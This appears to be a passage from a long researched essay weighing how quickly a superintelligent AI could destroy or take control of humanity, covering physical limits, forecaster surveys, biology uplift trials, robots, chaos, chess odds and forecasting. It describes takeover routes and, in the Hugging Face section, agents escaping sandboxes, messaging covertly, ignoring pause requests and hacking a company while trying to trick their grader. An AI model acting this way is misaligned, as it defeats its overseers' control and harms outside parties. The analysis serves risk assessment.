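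The RAND team points out that a capable attacker might combine several methods. Two methods that each miss 1% of people would together miss only 0.01% if escaping one made a person no more likely to escape the other. In practice, people in a remote valley would have a good chance of escaping both.

A fast first attack could also fail, because an AI that still needed people to run the power stations might shut down after it, with hundreds of millions of people still alive. The team warns that a small population with no functioning society would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. The attack might then cause extinction centuries later, but people would have had a long time to recover first.

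### Limits on speed

Something that copied itself, like the microscopic factories in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, might avoid the slow search for survivors. If it doubled every hour, one copy would become about 10³⁰ copies in 100 hours. Physics limits how fast any such machine could work.

One limit is waste heat. Suppose the machines convert all the living matter on Earth, about 10¹⁵ kilograms when dry, and use 100 megajoules of energy per kilogram. That is about as much as three litres of petrol release when they burn. The total is 10²³ joules. The Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so if the job takes *t* seconds, the machines give off an average of

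10²³ / (5.1 × 10¹⁴ × *t*)

watts per square metre.

| Time to convert all living matter | Waste heat (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|
| One day | 2,300 |
| One week | 320 |
| One month | 75 |
| Two years | 3 |

For comparison, the Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Machines that finished in a week would heat the planet more than the Sun does. That much heat would make the machines very easy to see, but it would itself be deadly. Machines that took two years would add only about as much warming as human activity has so far. Satellites could probably detect that, and people would have months to respond.

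Distance is another limit. Once fast machines had covered one square kilometre, they would need 29 more doublings to cover the Earth, which would take 29 hours at one doubling an hour. But the far side of the Earth is 20,000 kilometres away, so to get there in that time, some of them would have to travel at nearly 700 kilometres an hour, close to the speed of an airliner. If they drifted at 40 kilometres an hour, the journey would take three weeks.

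These limits don't rule out destroying all life within two years, but they make it very hard to do so both quickly and secretly. They matter much less for an attack aimed only at people, because humans make up about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's living matter and a disease spreads without giving off noticeable heat.

The climate scenario is slower. Suppose that even the poles become uninhabitable only after the top 100 metres of the ocean warm by 30°C. That takes about nine billion joules per square metre of the Earth's surface. If the planet kept all the sunlight it absorbed and lost no heat to space, which no real gas could achieve, the warming would take about 14 months. If extra gases held back a tenth as much heat, it would take more than 11 years, and the attacker would first have to make the gases. Land would warm faster than the sea, so parts of the world would become unbearable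 earlier, but this would not kill everyone within two years. The only scenario that the RAND team called a true extinction threat therefore doesn't support the claim that humanity could be destroyed quickly.

### Taking control first

Critics object that the team considered only known dangers, although a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to these. This is the earlier argument about weapons nobody has thought of, which doesn't show that such a weapon exists.

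They also object that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. On 14 May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 7,800 of the Dutch population of 9 million. The Netherlands then surrendered. On this view, an AI would need only to show enough force to make resistance look pointless, and it could spread false stories to weaken people's will to resist. Once in control, it could kill everyone by any means and take as long as it wanted.

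The example leaves out the German army, which had been fighting its way through the Netherlands for five days, and the German threat to bomb Utrecht next. A newly built AI would have to find something that frightened people as much. The number of deaths is also a poor guide to whether a country will give in. Britain fought on after bombing killed about 43,000 civilians between September 1940 and May 1941, a share of its population roughly seven times as large as the Dutch one. The Soviet Union won the war despite losing about one in seven of its people.

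The German occupation of the Netherlands after the surrender supports the critics better. The Germans murdered about three-quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews, with the help of a detailed population register and local officials. They could not have done this from outside the country, and even with control of the police and the records, they took years and did not find everyone.

The critics' argument replaces rapid extinction with rapid loss of control. The AI would have to take power quickly, but it could kill people over a generation if necessary. Vermeer's survivors would then be much less reassuring, because the AI ruling them could take its time finding them. But the critics have to explain how an AI would make every government with an army submit, and how it would stay in power afterwards. Grace's evidence about how people gain and keep power applies directly to this plan.

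RAND also studies loss of control as a separate risk. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any situation where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. This would include an AI that escaped for a week and did serious damage before people shut it down, which is much less severe than humanity losing the power to decide its own future.

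Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged AI systems at the time unable to cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But Axios mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

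### What forecasters disagree about

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute study of why informed people disagree so much about these risks. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and talked in pairs. By the end, each group could explain the other's arguments well, but neither had changed its mind much. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

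"Existential catastrophe" here means extinction, or a collapse that keeps humanity below a million people, or extremely poor, for at least a million years. The researchers also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 60% of people within five years. Comparing the two answers lets us roughly separate the initial deaths from what follows.

| By 2100 | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
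|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% |
| Second figure as a share of the first | 12% | 63% |

The groups' estimates of the chance that AI will kill most people differ by a factor of 32, but their estimates of the chance that such a disaster would become permanent differ by a factor of only about five. This comparison is rough because an existential catastrophe could take longer than five years and medians don't combine neatly. But it fits the researchers' conclusion that the groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive. Much of the disagreement is probably about whether AI will become powerful and hostile in time.

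AI experts and superforecasters in the institute's larger 2022 tournament also apparently expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, which is a quarter as high. The superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%, so their figure for extinction was just under a fifth of their figure for catastrophe.

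Participants in the 2023 study still argued about how hard it would be to kill everyone. The sceptics thought that existing weapons could hardly do it, that exotic ones were unlikely to arrive by 2100, and that the logistics would be enormous even with a new weapon. One of them pointed out that about three-quarters of the people in Papua New Guinea live off the land in rural areas. If they were the only survivors, more than seven million people would remain.

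The worried group replied that a superintelligence could first change the world in ways that made people easier to reach. It might do this over years of rapid economic growth, while people were pleased with the results. This is a reasonable answer to the point about Papua New Guinea, but like the argument from the Dutch surrender, it implies a much slower plan, because the AI must spend years running things before it attacks.

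The groups' largest disagreement about timing was over when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. Many sceptics, then, expect something like the gradual version of the danger but reject the rapid one.

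The groups were small, and the researchers picked them because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the worried participants. The medians therefore don't show what experts in general believe, and they are also from 2023. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a newer panel of experts and superforecasters raised its expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to May 2026.

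Evidence by 2030 might bring the two sides slightly closer. The best question for this was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The researchers expected the answer to remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate about tenfold, to 1.3%, if AI systems killed growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030.

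Past accuracy also doesn't show whether the superforecasters or the experts are right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares predictions from the 2022 tournament with what had happened by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions.

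## How a mind without a body would get things done

The sceptics in the 2023 study thought killing everyone would be an enormous logistical task, even with a new weapon. An AI would have a more basic problem, because it is software and can't pick up a test tube or open a valve. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on the safety of robots, write that digital intelligence "acts on the physical world only through human hands." Even with a complete and correct plan, an AI would still need a way to carry it out.

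People have proposed four ways an AI could act without a body. It could hire or deceive people, take over computer systems, use robots, or wait for people to give it authority.

### Other people's hands

To hire people, an AI needs money, a believable reason for the work, and somebody with the right skills. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab." People could discover the plan if an assistant talked, a bank questioned a payment, or a supplier questioned an order.

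A technician experienced enough to do the work may well realise what it is for. A novice is easier to fool but may not be able to do the work, so it matters how far an AI's advice can make up for a lack of skill.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, five tasks from a branch of biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and participants had to pick their materials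 from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the test. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Experts had predicted 27%, and superforecasters 12%.

With so few successes, the test could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that the AI group was about 1.4 times as likely as the internet group to succeed on a typical task, but the 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean the AI made success less likely, to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the top of the range was 2.35, which would still raise the success rate only from 6.6% to about 15%.

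The AI did seem to help people get started. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on all but one of them.

A lack of tacit knowledge probably explains part of the failure. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any other source, including any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what an expert's hands do and what a healthy sample looks like. But it doesn't explain all of the failure. More than half of the internet group managed one task that the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a teacher in the laboratory. On another task, the models' frequent wrong answers caused much of the trouble.

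A stronger model would make fewer of those mistakes. It could also watch a novice through a camera and correct the work, though it wouldn't make the novice's hands steadier. The trial didn't test this kind of supervision, because the participants decided when to ask for help. They sent about 23 messages a day, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could do. But the trial was easier than a real project in one important way, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately.

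An AI with money could try to make up for a low success rate by hiring more people. If each novice had a 6.6% chance of success, at least one of twenty would succeed about three times in four. But if each of the twenty also had a 5% chance of telling someone, all of them would keep the secret only about one time in three.

### Breaking into computers

An AI can take over a computer without hands by using a flaw in the software or an exposed password. Access records, alarms and services that stop working may reveal the break-in.

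The best evidence of what AI systems can do this way comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them as thousands of agents (programs that take a series of actions on their own), each in an isolated virtual computer. Some agents found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt learned during six days at OpenAI.

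About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to trick the program that marked their answers. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others divided these up and passed parts on.

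Karnofsky's argument assumes that many AI systems could act together. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds did so within days without anyone setting up an organisation for them, though they didn't coordinate especially well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that ignored requests to pause and got in one another's way. Some refused to take part, and one vetoed another's proposal to email a real person to ask for access. One agent stopped because it judged the attack to be unauthorised, then carried on when another posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A hostile AI might therefore be able to recruit other AI systems just by sounding as if it were in charge.

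The attack was also pointless. The agents had found a way to get the right answers within hours, but they wrongly believed the marking program would check their method. Hundreds of agents worked for days on the same assumption, a weakness one would expect in a workforce of near-identical minds.

People noticed the agents' activity but were slow to understand it. A team at OpenAI saw some of it in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 4 July, the activity knocked out a service that OpenAI used. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not connect its agents with the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it and about eight weeks after the first sighting. A delay that long could be disastrous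 if an attack took a month, but it would leave time to respond if the attack took a year.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. It says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The fact that people caught them is therefore weak evidence of how soon people would catch an AI that was trying to hide. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during tests.

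All the known effects were digital. The agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied private code and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Someone who breaks into a laboratory's computers can read its records and perhaps place orders in its name, but people still have to do most of the laboratory work. For a plan that needs a physical weapon, hacking is therefore mainly a way to get money, information and control of machines that already exist.

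### Robots and permission

An AI could do physical work through robots if enough capable ones existed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how close that is. Cotra, whose figures Karnofsky used, now works at METR, and Lee is a journalist who has long written about robots. Cotra says manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these aren't very useful yet, mainly because of their software. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. He says a robot needs a sensitive hand to pick something up without crushing it, and its motors wear out, while a human body can work for decades.

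Lee's experience with simpler machines has made him cautious. Six years earlier he had reported on a wheeled robot that delivered lunches at a university, traveling at four miles an hour. It worked well, and he wrote that such robots might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere.

An AI that took over somebody else's robots would also be easy to notice, because the owner would see that they had stopped doing their jobs. The robots would soon need charging and repair. Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, describes a stopgap in which superintelligences coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Lee thinks AI could direct people this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hopes people wouldn't accept it.

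The AI might not have to steal or trick anyone if people gave it authority. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI companies might put their systems in charge of fleets of robots "while congratulating themselves on their boldness." The AI would need people's trust, which usually takes a long record of good work. If it ran a chemical company, it could legally order materials, hire staff and rent buildings, and would have to hide only the purpose of a few orders. An auditor who compared those orders with what the company sold might notice something odd, so the AI would be more likely to go undetected if managers approved orders without reading them. The owners could also take back its authority, unless they could no longer run the company without it.

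This way is probably the easiest of the four to keep secret, but it is slow, so it fits the gradual version of the danger better than the rapid one.

### Who would keep the power on

An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run the power stations, repair the electricity grid and make computer chips. A post on the AI Impacts blog argues that murdering all humans would therefore be suicide for the AI. The specialised chips it runs on last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

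The AI would need what Cotra calls *self-sufficiency*. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. The systems would have to run the mines, factories and power stations as well as the computers. In January 2026 Cotra wrote that this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years, and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening.

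Their disagreement is partly about how fast robot production can grow. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Suppose 20 million robots could replace those people, factories now make 10,000 robots a year, and that rate doubles every *d* years. After *t* years, the factories will have made about

14,400 × *d* × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1)

robots.

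| Production doubles every | Time to make 20 million robots |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 19 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 6 months | just under 6 years |
| 3 months | 3 years |
| 1 month | 14 months |

Production would have to double about every eight weeks to reach 20 million robots within two years. A robot that worked day and night might replace four people, but that would reduce the number of doublings needed by only two. The calculation also assumes that the robots can do the work and don't wear out.

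Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes one of the most careful arguments for fast growth. He uses American government figures on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate that an economy run entirely by machines could double its output about once a year, because it could build its own workers. Investors would have a strong reason to fund this, since a $30,000 robot that replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

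But hardly any of that economy exists yet. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four. He thinks robot production could go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, much faster than doubling every year. His forecast starts only once AI can do the thinking that people do at work, which he says current systems aren't close to doing. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo expects superintelligent systems to be faster still, and imagines them converting car factories and creating a robot economy in months. That depends on AI becoming superintelligent first, and on the factories' owners or governments allowing it to do this.

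Binder argues that even if one task in 20 could never be automated, the economy could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people could move into the jobs that still needed them. But that wouldn't help an AI that wants everyone dead, because this economy would stop without people to do those tasks. Lee expects roughly this kind of partial automation, with machines doing 95% to 99% of many jobs and a person doing the rest.

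A commenter on the AI Impacts post complains that the post overstates the difficulty because it never looks at the problem from the AI's side. An AI might not need to keep all of today's industry going. It could store spare chips, run a small data centre on solar panels and rebuild the rest slowly. It could also spare some people. Cotra points out that once only a few thousand or a few hundred are necessary, an AI might manage with people it had coerced or won over. However, humanity would not be extinct until the AI had replaced those people too, and the stored chips would help only if it could learn to make new ones before they ran out. To be sure it could make them, it would have to practise. The AI Impacts post argues that people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

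An AI that plans to survive therefore has a strong reason not to kill everyone soon after it is built. This is a particular problem for the route through nearby ideas, because the first system to think of a lethal weapon might have to wait years before it could safely use it. The wait would give people time to discover the plan. But waiting might not look suspicious, since Cotra expects companies to automate their factories as fast as they can for their own reasons. Once the factories were automated, the AI would no longer need people, and the attack itself could still be quick.

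None of this restrains an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. It might have a goal it could achieve in an afternoon, or it might be obeying a cult that wanted everyone dead, including its own members. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others, so AI systems don't always act to preserve themselves. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power or kill anyone. That makes an AI acting for itself somewhat less worrying, but it doesn't apply to an AI following a murderous person's orders.

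Even an AI indifferent to survival would have to keep running long enough to finish the job, as Vermeer points out in Scientific American.

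## How far better planning and persuasion outweigh resources

A newly built AI would have far fewer people, machines and weapons than the humans opposing it, so it would have to make up the difference by planning and persuading better. How much it could gain depends on how far those skills can exceed human ability, which varies enormously by task.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares how much room three games leave for a smarter mind to outperform people. Noughts and crosses leaves none, and chess leaves a lot. Pinball leaves little, even though people are very bad at predicting where the ball will go, because the ball's motion is *chaotic*, which means that tiny differences at the start grow exponentially.

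### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts works this out for a simplified pinball table with three round discs and no friction. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between any two discs is 5 centimetres. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible.

Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit the curved edge of a disc at slightly different points, where the angle of the surface differs by at least *d*/*R*. Bouncing doubles that difference, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, the distance between them is at least

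2*L* × *d* / *R*

which is 5*d*. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by about five. If the player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces is 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so one ball could hit the middle of a disc while the other missed it completely.

Better instruments help surprisingly little.

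| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error is as large as a disc's radius |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| A tenth of a millimetre | 4 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 7 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

Measuring the ball's position to within an atom's width instead of a tenth of a millimetre is a million times more precise, but it lets us predict only eight more bounces. Nobody can predict much further than that, because under quantum mechanics a more exact position makes the ball's speed less certain.

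### What chaos rules out

The same limit applies to some things more important than pinball, such as the weather. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place. Parts of the brain can also behave chaotically, and AI Impacts estimates that small errors there typically take less than a second to grow. Even a perfect copy of such a brain would soon behave differently from the original.

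This rules out some stories about superintelligence. In one, an AI locked in a box says something that makes its listener speak to the next person in a slightly different tone, which starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with machines killing everyone. To plan this, the AI would have to predict exactly how each person would react to the one before. Chaos may also prevent an AI from finding the perfect argument by simulating someone's brain and trying thousands of sentences on the simulation.

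AI Impacts admits that few people's worries depend on the story about the box. Heninger and Johnson also say nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, and people are obviously predictable in many ways. For example, you can be fairly sure that a friend who hates flying will take the train.

A planner can also avoid most of the problem by correcting its course. Suppose a pinball player could measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back into line after every bounce. The error would never get much above half a millimetre, and the ball could stay between the discs indefinitely. Real experts can't nudge the ball like this, so they catch it on a flipper and aim for ramps where its path is predictable.

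Plans that involve people work in a similar way. Suppose a plan needs ten people in a row to do as the planner expects, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. The plan then has an 11% chance of working. If the planner can see each failure and retry that step once, the chance rises to 66%, and if it can retry each step twice, the chance rises to 92%, even though it is no better at predicting people. But every extra attempt gives somebody another chance to notice, so an AI that relied on corrections would find it harder to keep its plan secret.

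Other plans don't depend on exact predictions. A fraudster who sends a million emails doesn't know who will answer, but if one person in ten thousand does, the fraudster has a hundred victims. Chaos rules out the plans that seem most like magic, but not the kinds generals and criminals already use. People also may not yet have found most of what is predictable. Forecasters can now predict a storm three days ahead, which nobody could do in 1800, when the weather was just as chaotic.

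### Longer plans, smaller gains

In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. A supercomputer forecasts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb does, but for a day next summer, nobody can do much better than look up the average for the date. They expect business and politics to work the same way, because so many people are reacting to one another.

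They conclude that an AI engineer might be far better than a human engineer, but that an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human one with AI advisers. Like Grace, they point out that humans would have their own AI tools, which could write secure software, check for intrusions and do other short tasks.

Their evidence on leaders comes from tests that the Swedish army gave to young men, matched with the jobs those men later held.

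| Occupation | Average test score (standard deviations above the mean) | Yearly earnings (thousands of kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more staff | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 staff | 0.4 | 675 |

On an IQ scale, the doctors average about 118 and the heads of the largest firms about 113. Barak and Edelman say that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of people, who score about three standard deviations above the mean.

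The table fits their theory less well than they suggest. Among the business leaders, the average score rises steadily with firm size, and the head of a larger firm presumably has to plan further ahead and deal with more people. How they sorted the jobs is also debatable. A reader of the essay pointed out that scientists often follow programmes that take decades, while many companies think mainly about the next quarter.

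AI Impacts has another explanation for the Swedish figures. If people with the highest scores tend to have a little less of something else that leaders need, such as charisma, firms will choose leaders with a mixture of both. An AI might not face that trade-off. AI Impacts also says that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic situation is difficult, so the best possible play may still take great skill, even if each extra bit of intelligence adds less. It accepts that Barak and Edelman have shown the gap between humans and a superintelligence may be smaller than expected, but it does not accept that the gap is close to zero.

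The argument also applies much better to planning than to inventing. Barak and Edelman count designing a bridge as a short-term task, because engineers can judge the design before anyone builds it. By that standard, designing a weapon is often a short-term task too, and they expect AI to be very good at those. The long-term work would be the rest of the plan, such as setting up companies, getting a laboratory and avoiding detection for a year or more.

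### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players can measure how much skill makes up for a lack of resources by playing at *odds*, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. In the past few years, volunteers have adapted a free chess program called Leela Chess Zero to play this way against people, and its results have surprised even the grandmasters who lost to it.

VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports that in March 2024 the ordinary program gave the Czech grandmaster David Navara a knight and lost 7–3. The volunteers then trained a version specially for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an unofficial match in which that version gave the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman a knight and won, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses.

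Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, reported later results in two forum threads, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). The last result below comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The human has a few minutes for the whole game in blitz and an hour or more in classical chess.

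| Human side | Leela's missing piece | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | Knight | Blitz | Leela won 8.5–0.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin, a former US champion aged 60 | Knight | Classical | Benjamin won 4.5–3.5 |
| 17 club players and masters | Rook | Classical | Leela won 22–9 |

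Leela wins these games by making them complicated. According to Kaufman, it avoids swapping pieces because being behind by nine to eight is better than being behind by five to four. It waits for the human to miss something, then catches up a little at a time. In Jerusalem, no one who started a rook ahead beat it with a computer-scored accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

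In another contest, Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to win a series of 30 blitz games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize with a score of 20–14.

So skill can outweigh a real material disadvantage, but the disadvantage is smaller than it sounds. Chess players usually count a pawn as one point and a queen as nine, which gives each side 39 points at the start, excluding the king. Leela has 92% of its opponent's material without a knight, 87% without a rook, and 77% without a queen. A newly built AI with rented computers and a few helpers would have far less than three-quarters of humanity's resources.

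The results also suggest that a small lead in skill would make up for only a little lost material. VnExpress puts Leela's strength at over 3,600 Elo points, and the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in classical games Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated 2,600 if it gave up a knight, or one rated 2,400 if it gave up a rook. A lead of about 1,000 points is therefore worth a knight, which Kaufman values at three pawns at the start of the game, and another 200 points are worth about one more pawn. At those rates, a lead of 100 points, which a mildly superhuman player might have, would make up for between a third and a half of a pawn. This figure is rough because ratings for computers and humans aren't strictly comparable.

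Time also matters a great deal. At rook odds, Leela performed at a rating of about 2,900 in blitz against top grandmasters, but about 2,300 in the classical games in Jerusalem. The 600-point gap is approximate because the opponents were different people. In a 60-move game, the humans had about 24 times as long to think in classical as in blitz, while Leela still moved at blitz speed. This gives some support to the view that a clever opponent is dangerous because of its speed. People would be in a much better position if they had years to respond to an AI rather than days.

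Chess also favours the machine. The rules never change, and both players can see the whole board. Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself by June 2024, and its odds versions have played over a million against people, whereas an AI would have no practice games against a civilisation. The humans had to play without computers, a restriction that wouldn't apply in a real conflict. They also couldn't switch Leela off. Leela once forfeited a game because a Windows update restarted the computer, and Kaufman left that loss out of its record, but a similar failure would count in a fight for control of the world.

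In other respects, the rules of chess limit Leela. It can't bribe the opponent's pieces, invent new ones or pretend to be on the other side. An AI that could do such things might overcome a much larger disadvantage. How much larger depends on how good AI can become at predicting and influencing what people do.

### Predicting events

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't clearly beat trained humans at forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI systems have improved very quickly at forecasting. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a website where people compete to predict events, said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but that on current trends AI would pass them by mid-2027.

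On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, while humans came third and fourth. One question was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. In the summer of 2025, Metaculus's own AI entry had come 37th.

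Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, says such results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. When many entrants compete, the winner has usually been lucky as well as good. A stricter comparison sets a team of professional forecasters against a team of AI systems on the same questions. The professionals had won every such comparison so far, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

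ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a result in between. In July the institute's analysis suggested that the best AI systems had matched superforecasters. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, by Lightning Rod, a company with its own system in the ranking, notes that the typical superforecaster was still first, but by too little to rule out chance. It adds that the institute last surveyed the superforecasters in 2024, on different questions.

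AI systems have drawn level but haven't clearly won, so the prediction about forecasting has narrowly held. It could easily fail within a year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats the contest on ordinary questions as over and discusses harder ones. A plan depends on answers to conditional questions, such as what a government will do if its electricity fails. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

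There is also good evidence that more skilled forecasters can predict further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. That is a fivefold difference between groups of humans, over most of a year. The gains from skill haven't vanished over the period that matters for rapid destruction, though Barak and Edelman may be right that they shrink eventually. Nobody knows whether a better mind could be as reliable at 1,500 days or only at 330.

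An AI can also use good forecasts to make money, which it would need to hire people. One developer of a forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it is a poor guide to what most systems could earn. Another company's AI made a more ordinary 6% on $100,000 over the summer.

### Persuading people

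The prediction about persuasion is harder to test because it requires an AI both to persuade better than trained humans and to get people to act *against their own interests*. A system that won every debate and raised more for charity than any professional fundraiser would be an extraordinary persuader, but it wouldn't necessarily meet the second condition, since most people who give to charity are glad they did. Researchers can't ethically talk volunteers into ruining themselves, so experiments can come close to testing the prediction but can't test it fully.

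Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion. They point out that a large advantage in intelligence is worth little when trying to talk a child out of a toy. AI Impacts adds that if nobody can predict exactly how a person will respond, an AI can't design a message that is certain to work. It suggests using the most effective brainwashing people have done to each other as a guide to the limits of persuasion, but it hasn't studied this.

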